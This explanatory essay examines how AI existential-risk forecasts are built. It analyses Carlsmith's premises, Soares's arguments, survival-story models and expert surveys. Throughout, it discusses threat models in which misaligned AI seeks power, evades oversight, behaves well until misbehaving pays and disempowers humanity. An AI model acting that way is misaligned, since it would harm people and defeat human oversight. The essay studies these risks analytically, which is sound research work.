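| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots unnecessary | 0.7% |
| Cost factor doubled to 0.32 | 0.8% |
| No derailments of any kind | 1.1% |
| Low cost certain | 2.5% |
| Low cost and faster learning both certain | 6.2% |
| Low cost, robots and mass production all unnecessary | 9.0% |

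Low cost is the most important single factor, but the result would stay below 10% even if any two factors became certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this as a sign that their conclusion is robust, which it would be if errors in the factors were unrelated. But they put six of the ten factors between 0.40 and 0.70 and often reject higher figures as overconfident, so any errors are probably in the same direction.

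Moderate changes in the same direction therefore have a large effect. Suppose we assign 0.8 each to algorithms and faster learning, 0.5 to low cost, the corrected 0.79 to chips and power, and 0.7 to avoiding every derailment, and leave robots at 0.6. The product is about 11%, some 27 times the original. These numbers are no better founded than the paper's, but none is extreme.

The two forecasters anticipated that 0.4% would sound too confident. They compared transformative AGI to one face of a 20-sided die. They listed 20 futures without it and two with it, which would suggest a starting estimate of 2/22, or 9%. They admitted that someone who listed 20 futures with it and two without it could start from 91%.

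The low result comes partly from the definition, as the last row of the table shows. Without the requirements for low cost, robots and mass production, the original estimates give a 9% chance of AGI that learns faster than people. Also removing the requirement for faster learning raises this to 23%. These figures are rough because the estimates for regulation and war assumed an AI that was becoming cheap.

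Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that the fundamental problems of aligning AI and avoiding human extinction will not become pressing within 20 years. But earlier in the paper they set aside disasters in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a deadly virus, because cost would not matter in those cases. An AI that is too expensive to replace office workers could still be dangerous, and their 0.4% estimate does not cover that risk.

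## Catastrophe estimates built from necessary conditions or alternative routes

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that people will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. Unlike the 0.4% forecast for 2043, his estimate concerns catastrophe itself, so it doesn't depend on cheap AI workers or mass-produced robots. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Extinction is the clearest case, but he thinks a permanent loss of power would very probably count too.

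### Carlsmith's six premises

The systems Carlsmith worries about beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would do for them. Such a system with the wrong goals has a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Each probability in the table assumes that the rows above it are true.

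| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
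| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth figure is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still far less severe than humans losing control.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to above 10%. Modest increases in the individual estimates are enough to double the product. Raising the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%.

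Carlsmith warned that his estimate may suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy and depend too much on the number of premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the resulting estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

He also called the 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In a later online discussion, he said he didn't think these cases made up more than about half of the risk. Neither figure includes the risk from people misusing AI or from harmful systems that don't seek power.

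To check whether the number of premises affected his estimate, Carlsmith wrote a version with three. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. It should be at least as high as the six-premise figure, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, but the shortfall is tiny compared with his uncertainty. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that the method works, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately made his numbers consistent.

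Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can also mislead, because readers may not see how many things have to happen.

### Why a fast takeoff is not on the list

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about takeoff speed. He doesn't treat a sudden jump in AI abilities as essential to the case for worrying, though some writers do. If progress is gradual, people will probably see smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and may respond with recalls, laws or bans. A fast takeoff leaves less time to notice such failures and respond.

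But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that the response will work. Safe systems may cost more or do less than risky ones, so careful companies could lose out to careless ones. Some systems may also behave well for years after release because misbehaving wouldn't benefit them yet.

Takeoff speed therefore affects the probability of the fifth premise without being a necessary step. Suppose a fast takeoff has a one in three chance, and the fifth premise has a 60% chance if takeoff is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. The weighted average is Carlsmith's 40%. Treating a fast takeoff as necessary would leave out the slow cases, lowering the fifth premise's probability to 20% and the final estimate to 2.6%.

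### Reviewers who agree with themselves

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and many gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

A 2023 analysis of these answers found that they tended to rise and fall together. Reviewers who expected safe systems to be hard to build were also more likely to expect unsafe ones to take over. Those who expected strong incentives to build the systems were more likely to expect companies to release them in dangerous conditions. According to the analysis, general attitudes may explain both patterns. For example, someone who thinks technology often advances in sudden jumps will worry both about controlling AI and about how quickly it could take over. The sample was very small, though, and the analysis includes a warning to put almost no trust in its significance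 test.

Correlation between reviewers affects how to combine their answers, even though it doesn't prove that any of them forgot to condition one premise on another. Suppose one reviewer gives all six premises 90% and another gives all six 30%. Their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average to 27%. Averaging each premise first gives 60% for each, and 0.6⁶ is only 4.7%. The lower figure describes a world in which either reviewer is equally likely to be right about each premise, independently of the others. If their disagreement comes from one underlying question, such as how hard AI is to control, one of them is probably right about most of the list.

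The same analysis argued that omitted routes to catastrophe matter less here, because most catastrophes of the kind Carlsmith describes would require nearly all of his premises to be true. It made an exception for the third premise, since people might lose control to a large network of AIs that were each well behaved individually.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, disagrees with the starting point of estimates like Carlsmith's. He believes that most possible outcomes are disasters and that humanity must hit a small target to survive. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he complains that people keep attributing the opposite view to him, that humanity must hit a small target to destroy itself. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

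He lists many conditions for survival. There must be some way to use early AGI that keeps the world safe, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation needs time, so either it must be years ahead of its rivals or they must be very cautious. Governments must not interfere. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

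Soares admits that some of these items can substitute for others. For instance, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run company. He also raises the objection that if it is a mistake to make catastrophe look unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of many stages, it is the same mistake to make survival look unlikely that way.

He agrees that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and his main evidence is the American government's early response to COVID-19, when it obstructed private testing and discouraged people from using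 protective equipment.

A small example shows what this answer does to the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it meets each of three requirements with probability 0.9. Otherwise it meets each with probability 0.2. Taken alone, each requirement has a 27% chance, and multiplying the three gives 2%. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.08.

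That is four times as high but still leaves a 92% chance of ruin, so Soares can accept the correction and keep his conclusion. But the conclusion now depends on the 10% chance of a competent response, and hardly at all on the length of the list. If that chance were 40%, the chance of survival would be 30%.

The evidence on competence is mixed. Carlsmith gives examples of restraint that incentives alone might not have predicted: several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have guessed in 1950, and nobody is cloning people. One bad response to a pandemic does not settle the question, and Soares wrote before governments had paid much attention to advanced AI.

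Factors other than competence could also link the items. Soares says the whole model might be wrong for some other reason, and he allows that people might avoid the problem of aligning AI with human goals, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI.

In the comments, the physicist titotal, who criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that Soares's model assumes, but doesn't list as a premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. If the chance of this were 70% instead of nearly 100%, the 92% in the example above would fall to 64%. Soares's editor, Rob Bensinger, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor at science and easy to surpass. He pointed to Go, where a professional last beat the best program only about a year after a program first beat a professional. Because Go has fixed rules and needs no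 laboratory, this supports the claim that AI could become much smarter than people more than the claim that it would win a conflict with them.

### Must alignment succeed on two dozen counts?

A dialogue on the forum LessWrong contains the same objection to a technical version of Soares's argument. Its pessimist says that an AI that behaves well while weak may behave differently once people can no longer correct it. If two dozen things change between those two periods, developers would have to prepare for all of them on the first try.

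The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, since even 95% for each of 24 steps comes to only 29%. She offers image generators as a comparison. One training method improved their hands, birds, colours and composition together, though someone could have argued beforehand that a program would need to master each of these and that no team could solve so many separate problems.

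This points to a common cause that Soares doesn't discuss. If training generalises well, even a civilisation that isn't very competent might solve most of the problems on the list. The 24 problems would then be like 24 draws from a jar in which every jelly bean is the same colour. If that colour is equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance of drawing 24 blue beans is one in three, rather than one third to the power of 24.

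The pessimist calls the question stupid and never answers it, but some readers did. One noted that developers didn't get image generators right at the first attempt. They improved them over several years, and mistakes such as six-fingered hands did no harm. So the analogy supports the claim that the problems are linked, but not the claim that people can solve them without practice.

Another reader suggested checking whether a team has prevented problems or only fixed them after they occurred. A record of fixes gives little reason to expect the team to prevent the next problem, so a team that has repeatedly prevented problems deserves more trust. This is a better test than arguing over whether the true number of problems is 24 or one.

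A third reply was that the dangerous period might never begin. Better monitoring and defences might keep raising the level of ability a misaligned AI would need to do lasting harm. An AI that could take over today's world might then be harmless in a better defended one, although the defences would have to improve as fast as the AI does.

### Survival stories

Soares asks what has to go right for humanity to survive, while the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) how many separate ways it could survive. They begin with a two-premise argument for doom: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways.

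- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AIs have goals that stop them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. They give reasons to doubt each one. AI is improving quickly, and it might be able to destroy humanity without superintelligence if millions of human-level systems ran weapons and much of the economy. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AIs may conflict with people over resources, or because people plan to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

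To get a probability of doom, they estimate the chance that the first story fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Multiplying these four chances gives the probability that nothing saves humanity. The next table assumes, for simplicity, that each story has the same chance of failing.

| Chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones did | Doom with four stories | Doom with five stories |
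|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 59% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The philosophers conclude that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in their stories to rule out a significant risk. To get the risk of doom below 1%, someone needs about 68% confidence in each of the four stories, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The period they consider is a few thousand years. Giving a 68% chance to AI staying too weak to threaten anyone for that long would be bold, given the progress of the past few years. If the chance of success is 10% for a technical plateau, 20% for a ban, 60% for alignment and 50% for oversight, the probability of doom is 14%.

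Doom requires every safeguard to fail, so links between the stories make it more likely. For example, very fast AI progress could leave too little time for a ban, for alignment research and for good oversight. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a world in which each of the four safeguards fails with probability 0.95, and that in other worlds each fails with probability 0.35. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, which would imply a 6% chance of doom if the failures were independent. But the chance that all four fail is 0.25 × 0.95⁴ + 0.75 × 0.35⁴ ≈ 0.21. Links had the opposite effect in Soares's argument, where they made survival more likely because survival needed every item.

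The result also depends on how many ways of surviving the philosophers thought of. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has written his own premise-based argument for AI risk, pointed out one they missed. Many superhuman AIs might exist, some or all of them misaligned, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. People wouldn't oversee them in the usual sense, but could still survive.

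Dung argues that adding an "anything else" category doesn't fix this, because nobody can estimate the probability of futures they haven't thought of. He concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they miss some routes to disaster. A forecaster should use both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

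In their response, Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add many competing AIs as a fifth story. They accepted that their figure was an upper bound but doubted that it was much too high. They compared their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a babysitter cancelling. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the real reason were usually something else. The comparison is a little generous, since people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

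They also weren't sure how much the fifth story helps. If half of all superintelligent AIs were aligned and the AIs bargained peacefully, humanity might keep about half of the world's resources, which is better than a 50% chance of keeping all of them. But the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be stronger because safety features hold the aligned ones back.

Dung's bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A list that leaves out several routes to disaster can still overstate the risk if it assigns too high a probability to the routes it includes. The two kinds of estimate can also differ in scope. Carlsmith's 5% estimate stops at 2070 and covers only power-seeking AI, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years and include misuse, which partly explains any gap between the two totals.

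### The Bentham's Bulldog exchange

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thought they were far too confident and listed five stages at which humanity might avoid extinction.

| How humanity might escape | Chance of escape at this stage | Chance that disaster is still possible |
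|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways to align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AIs can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He made the general point with rounder numbers. Someone who gives each of the five stages a 90% chance of going wrong should put the chance of disaster at only 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% per stage, the chance is about a third. He still found 2.6% appallingly high, and he assigned about another 8% to other ways AI might soon cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, such as deliberate misuse.

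Max Harms, the MIRI researcher, replied in 2026 that the stages were an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had said that each figure assumed the earlier escapes had failed, but Harms thought the blogger's reasons showed otherwise. One reason for optimism about the third stage was that developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the behaviour they want. But the third stage already assumes that this kind of training wasn't enough. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which gives the same total but makes the optimism easier to see.

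A reader objected that Harms had taken the second stage to be about one technique, when the blogger probably meant current alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted this. The broader reading answers some of his criticism of the technique, but not his complaint about double counting. If current methods in general have failed, there is even less reason to expect more of the same methods to work in the third stage.

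Harms also applied the blogger's arithmetic to the fourth stage. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, band together, win, and then ban a technology that already exists. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about a third, well below the blogger's 60%.

This is a fair demonstration that 60% may be too high, but it is open to Harms's objection, because people who had noticed a dangerous AI, united against it and beaten it would surely be much more likely than usual to support a ban. Both men break only the step they doubt into smaller steps.

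The total more than triples, from 2.6% to 8.6%, if the chance of finding better alignment methods, once ordinary training has failed, falls to 40% and the chance of a successful shutdown falls to a third. Even 8.6% is still far from the near-certainty in the book.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% once people have built it is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's equivalent figure is 2.9% (2.6% divided by 90%). Using two stages also separates questions that call for different responses. A likely government ban lowers the total risk, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and people who campaign for a ban often think it would be dangerous.

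One comment on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong copy of Harms's reply, pointed out that if doom requires several conditions, survival requires only that one of them fails, so doom and survival can't both be improbable. A list of everything that must go right for survival and a list of everything that must go wrong for doom therefore can't both be complete if each gives a tiny probability.

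### Can the ending be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an endpoint can be predictable even when the path to it isn't, and they don't estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. By Harms's account of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict what will happen to a world that builds superintelligence, but hard to predict whether people will build it soon.

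The argument works well against a critic who asks exactly how AI would kill everyone. A superintelligence that wanted to win would choose from many methods, including some nobody has thought of, so ruling out one weapon hardly changes the outcome. This is why *AI 2027* could replace its bioweapon without changing its ending.

But the chess player knows that Stockfish is trying to win and has seen it beat stronger players. The corresponding claims about superintelligence are in dispute. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's explicit premises are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that no existing plan would prevent this. Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what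 will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

Calling the endpoint predictable therefore assumes what those steps were meant to establish. The chess analogy removes the need to predict each move, but someone still has to show that the AI is playing against us and is strong enough to win. If each of the book's three explicit premises has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* agreed with the thesis after adding "probably" before "dies". He also said it applies to superintelligence built with roughly current techniques and under roughly present conditions, so a new alignment method would not refute it.

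Harms defended the book as a short introduction and said that no single book on such a controversial subject should leave a newcomer extremely confident. That is sensible advice, but the authors' own confidence still lacks a full public explanation.

Another argument that the endpoint is predictable is based on counting possible outcomes. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider AI so powerful that people couldn't stop it from transforming the planet. Humans need particular temperatures, air, water and food, which most possible states of the Earth don't provide. If no one tries to make such an AI safe, it is therefore likely to leave the planet in a state people can't survive.

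This argument doesn't assume that the AI wants to fight anyone, so it is more general than the chess analogy. But a large number of possible bad outcomes doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely. Most ways of assembling aircraft parts produce something that can't fly, yet most aircraft fly because engineers don't assemble them at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the range of AIs people might build depends on how much effort goes into safety. The argument shows what to expect without that effort, and people mostly disagree about how well the effort will work.

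### Putting "and" and "or" in one model

Carlsmith multiplies conditions along one route, so his total leaves out the others. More recent work often starts with the routes. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill everyone into five groups by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. They point out that, by definition, humanity has to avoid all five to survive.

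*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) combines the two approaches. It sets out conditions for a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI, considers the risk from each route separately, and treats existential catastrophe as a set of possible outcomes. In such a model, a route leads to catastrophe only if all its conditions hold, but any one route is enough.

For illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that people build AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Three routes might then lead to catastrophe.

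| Route | Conditions, each given the earlier ones | Chance of the route |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | The AI is misaligned (0.3), nobody corrects it in time (0.5), it can win (0.6) | 9% |
| Deliberate misuse | Someone tries to kill everyone (0.5), safeguards fail (0.2), the attack works (0.1) | 1% |
| Gradual loss of control | Competition pushes people out of important decisions (0.2), nobody reverses it (0.25) | 5% |

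If the routes are independent once dangerous AI exists, the total risk is

0.8 × (1 − 0.91 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 11.5%.

The estimate would be 0.004% if all nine conditions were necessary and more than 99% if any one were enough by itself. All three calculations use the same probabilities for the individual conditions, so a reader who knows only that a scenario has nine conditions can conclude almost nothing about the risk.

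The structure also shows which changes would reduce the risk most. Halving the chance that anyone builds dangerous AI halves the total risk. Eliminating deliberate misuse lowers the total only to 10.8%, while halving the chance that a misaligned AI goes uncorrected lowers it to about 8.1%.

Such models can overstate risk as easily as they can understate it. If a forecaster gives ten independent routes a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is 40%, but with 1% each it is under 10%. Few people can tell a 1% route from a 5% one by intuition. One online critic calls this the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy and says that people rarely calculate the total probability, but instead say that the case for doom is disjunctive and leave readers to imagine a high number.

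Gradual routes to catastrophe are especially hard to fit into a list of conditions. In a response to the survival stories, Kate Vredenburgh distinguished decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, from risks that accumulate, as the causes of a financial crisis do. No single new AI system may raise an accumulating risk by much, so a forecaster may have no obvious stage to assign a probability to.

### Who has to prove what

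Carlsmith's numbers give a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding it, whichever he calculates first. To check this, he wrote positive versions of his argument, which list the ways humanity might be fine instead of the conditions for catastrophe.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal in a debate. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that most discussions start from the assumption that humanity will survive and explore how disaster could happen, while the survival stories start from the assumption of disaster and explore what could prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues chose their starting point partly because it makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive instead of only finding fault with stories of destruction. Soares makes the same demand of sceptics when he calls ruin the default.

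Whoever has to defend the longer chain of steps is at a disadvantage, because people rarely give a step a probability close to 100%. Someone with no strong opinions might give 50% to each step in a five-step argument. The chance of doom is then 3% if doom requires all five steps, but 97% if survival does.

Dung argues that neither side can assume it is right until the other disproves it. No past technology has wiped people out, which favours survival, but none was smarter than its makers. A forecaster can at least estimate the risk twice, once from the conditions a catastrophe requires and once from the alternative routes to one. If the results are 3% and 97%, the 50% figures given to the individual steps were not really estimates, and the forecaster needs to reconsider those steps.

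## Surveys of experts on routes and outcomes

A survey can show how experts weigh different scenarios and whether their answers are consistent, but not how many steps superintelligence requires. AI researchers are also not known to be good forecasters. In the largest survey of these researchers, from autumn 2023, two similar questions about when machines could do all human work produced dates almost 70 years apart.

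### Every task or every occupation?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

For one question, respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their 1,714 usable answers combined to give a 50% chance by 2047. For another question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 774 answers combined to give a 50% chance by 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

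These dates look inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second milestone should therefore arrive no later than the first, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap first appeared in a 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017). Of the 1,634 researchers surveyed, 352 (21%) replied.

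| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought a disruption quite likely. Researchers who gave full automation an 80% chance by 2116 if science continues, and no chance otherwise, would need to put the chance of a disruption at about 38% to reach a total of 50%.

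Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", and others may have ignored the instruction about adoption. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Naming particular jobs may have brought the hardest ones to mind. This may have changed people's judgment, just as naming particular cases did in the laboratory experiments on unpacking.

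Of the jobs respondents named, the largest group, with 91 answers, was in computing and mathematics, although coding comes first in the staged route to superintelligence. Some respondents may have been thinking of research jobs, which AI has not taken over. Still, experts can be wrong about the order of the steps as well as their dates.

Even changing the form of the question had a large effect on the answers. Half of the researchers gave the probability that machines would do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 in the second's.

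Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after machines could do every task. About 300 people answered each question. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 60% chance after 30 years. These estimates are closer to the decades Chalmers allowed than to the few months in *AI 2027*. But the median respondent also saw about an even chance that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The answers are compatible because faster progress need not produce superintelligence within two years.

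### Three questions about extinction

The same survey may contain a case of the conjunction fallacy. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Each person saw only one of three versions of the question.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
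| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI, so it should be no more probable than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by inability to control AI and 5% for one caused by AI advances. The 2023 result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error.

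The added cause may have made the event seem more likely, as in the Istanbul experiment. The figures don't show which group was closer to the truth. The third version, which adds a deadline instead of a cause, had a slightly lower mean than the first, as it should.

Other changes in wording can affect answers far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict the future. When FRI asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Grace and colleagues, who cite the same research, note that its participants were college graduates and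 that AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

### Which catastrophe do safety researchers expect?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how a catastrophe would happen. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. The question told people to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios":

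- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world;
- several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future;
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war between humans;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

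The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. The researchers disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

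If no single scenario dominates, ruling out the most famous one leaves most of the risk in place. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10% and attributes 15% of that risk to a single hostile AI. Proof that this scenario can't happen would lower their estimate only to about 8.6%. Ruling out a condition that several scenarios share would lower it more. The median researcher attributed a combined 50% of the risk to the three scenarios about misaligned AI, so proof that AI will never be misaligned would lower the 10% estimate to about 5%.

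But these answers don't show how large the total risk is. The researchers answered on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so one who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 50% could have given identical answers. Clarke also acknowledged that the scenarios overlap. The high figure for "other scenarios" suggests that the researchers did not consider the list complete, which supports Dung's warning about estimates that depend on listing every possibility.

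Of those who replied, 69% had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, a single hostile AI, since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these people may still have believed in a fast takeoff but come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

### Worried experts and sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. It chose them because they disagreed, so an average of all 22 would not represent any wider group. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

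The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information couldn't explain the disagreement, because reading new material and hearing the other side's arguments had not changed people's views much.

A gap this large could arise even if both groups saw the same number of steps on the way to catastrophe. If both used six conditions, as Carlsmith does, and each group gave all six the same probability, the concerned would need about 76% per condition and the sceptics about 33%. The gap could also come from a single condition that the concerned think fairly likely and the sceptics almost rule out. To tell these cases apart, an interviewer would have to ask both groups about the same conditions one at a time, as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's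 reviewers.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a larger panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance.

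The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share to expect is

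0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%,

well above the expert's own probability. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one said so. The institute corrected its report. It defended the wording on the grounds that nobody can objectively score a prediction of "rapid progress", but anyone can count the panel's votes.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same kind of scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. They kept 121 of these after checking who qualified. The response rate was 70% among superforecasters and 29% among the public.

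| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100% and that forecasts for the separate scenarios were compatible with the overall forecast. People whose answers failed these checks could revise them, but the revisions changed the results little.

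Each scenario combines many details. In the rapid one, AI finishes years of research in months or days, surpasses all freelance software engineers and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory. If respondents had judged the three descriptions literally, the probabilities they gave would have added up to far less than 100%, because most possible futures match none of the descriptions exactly.

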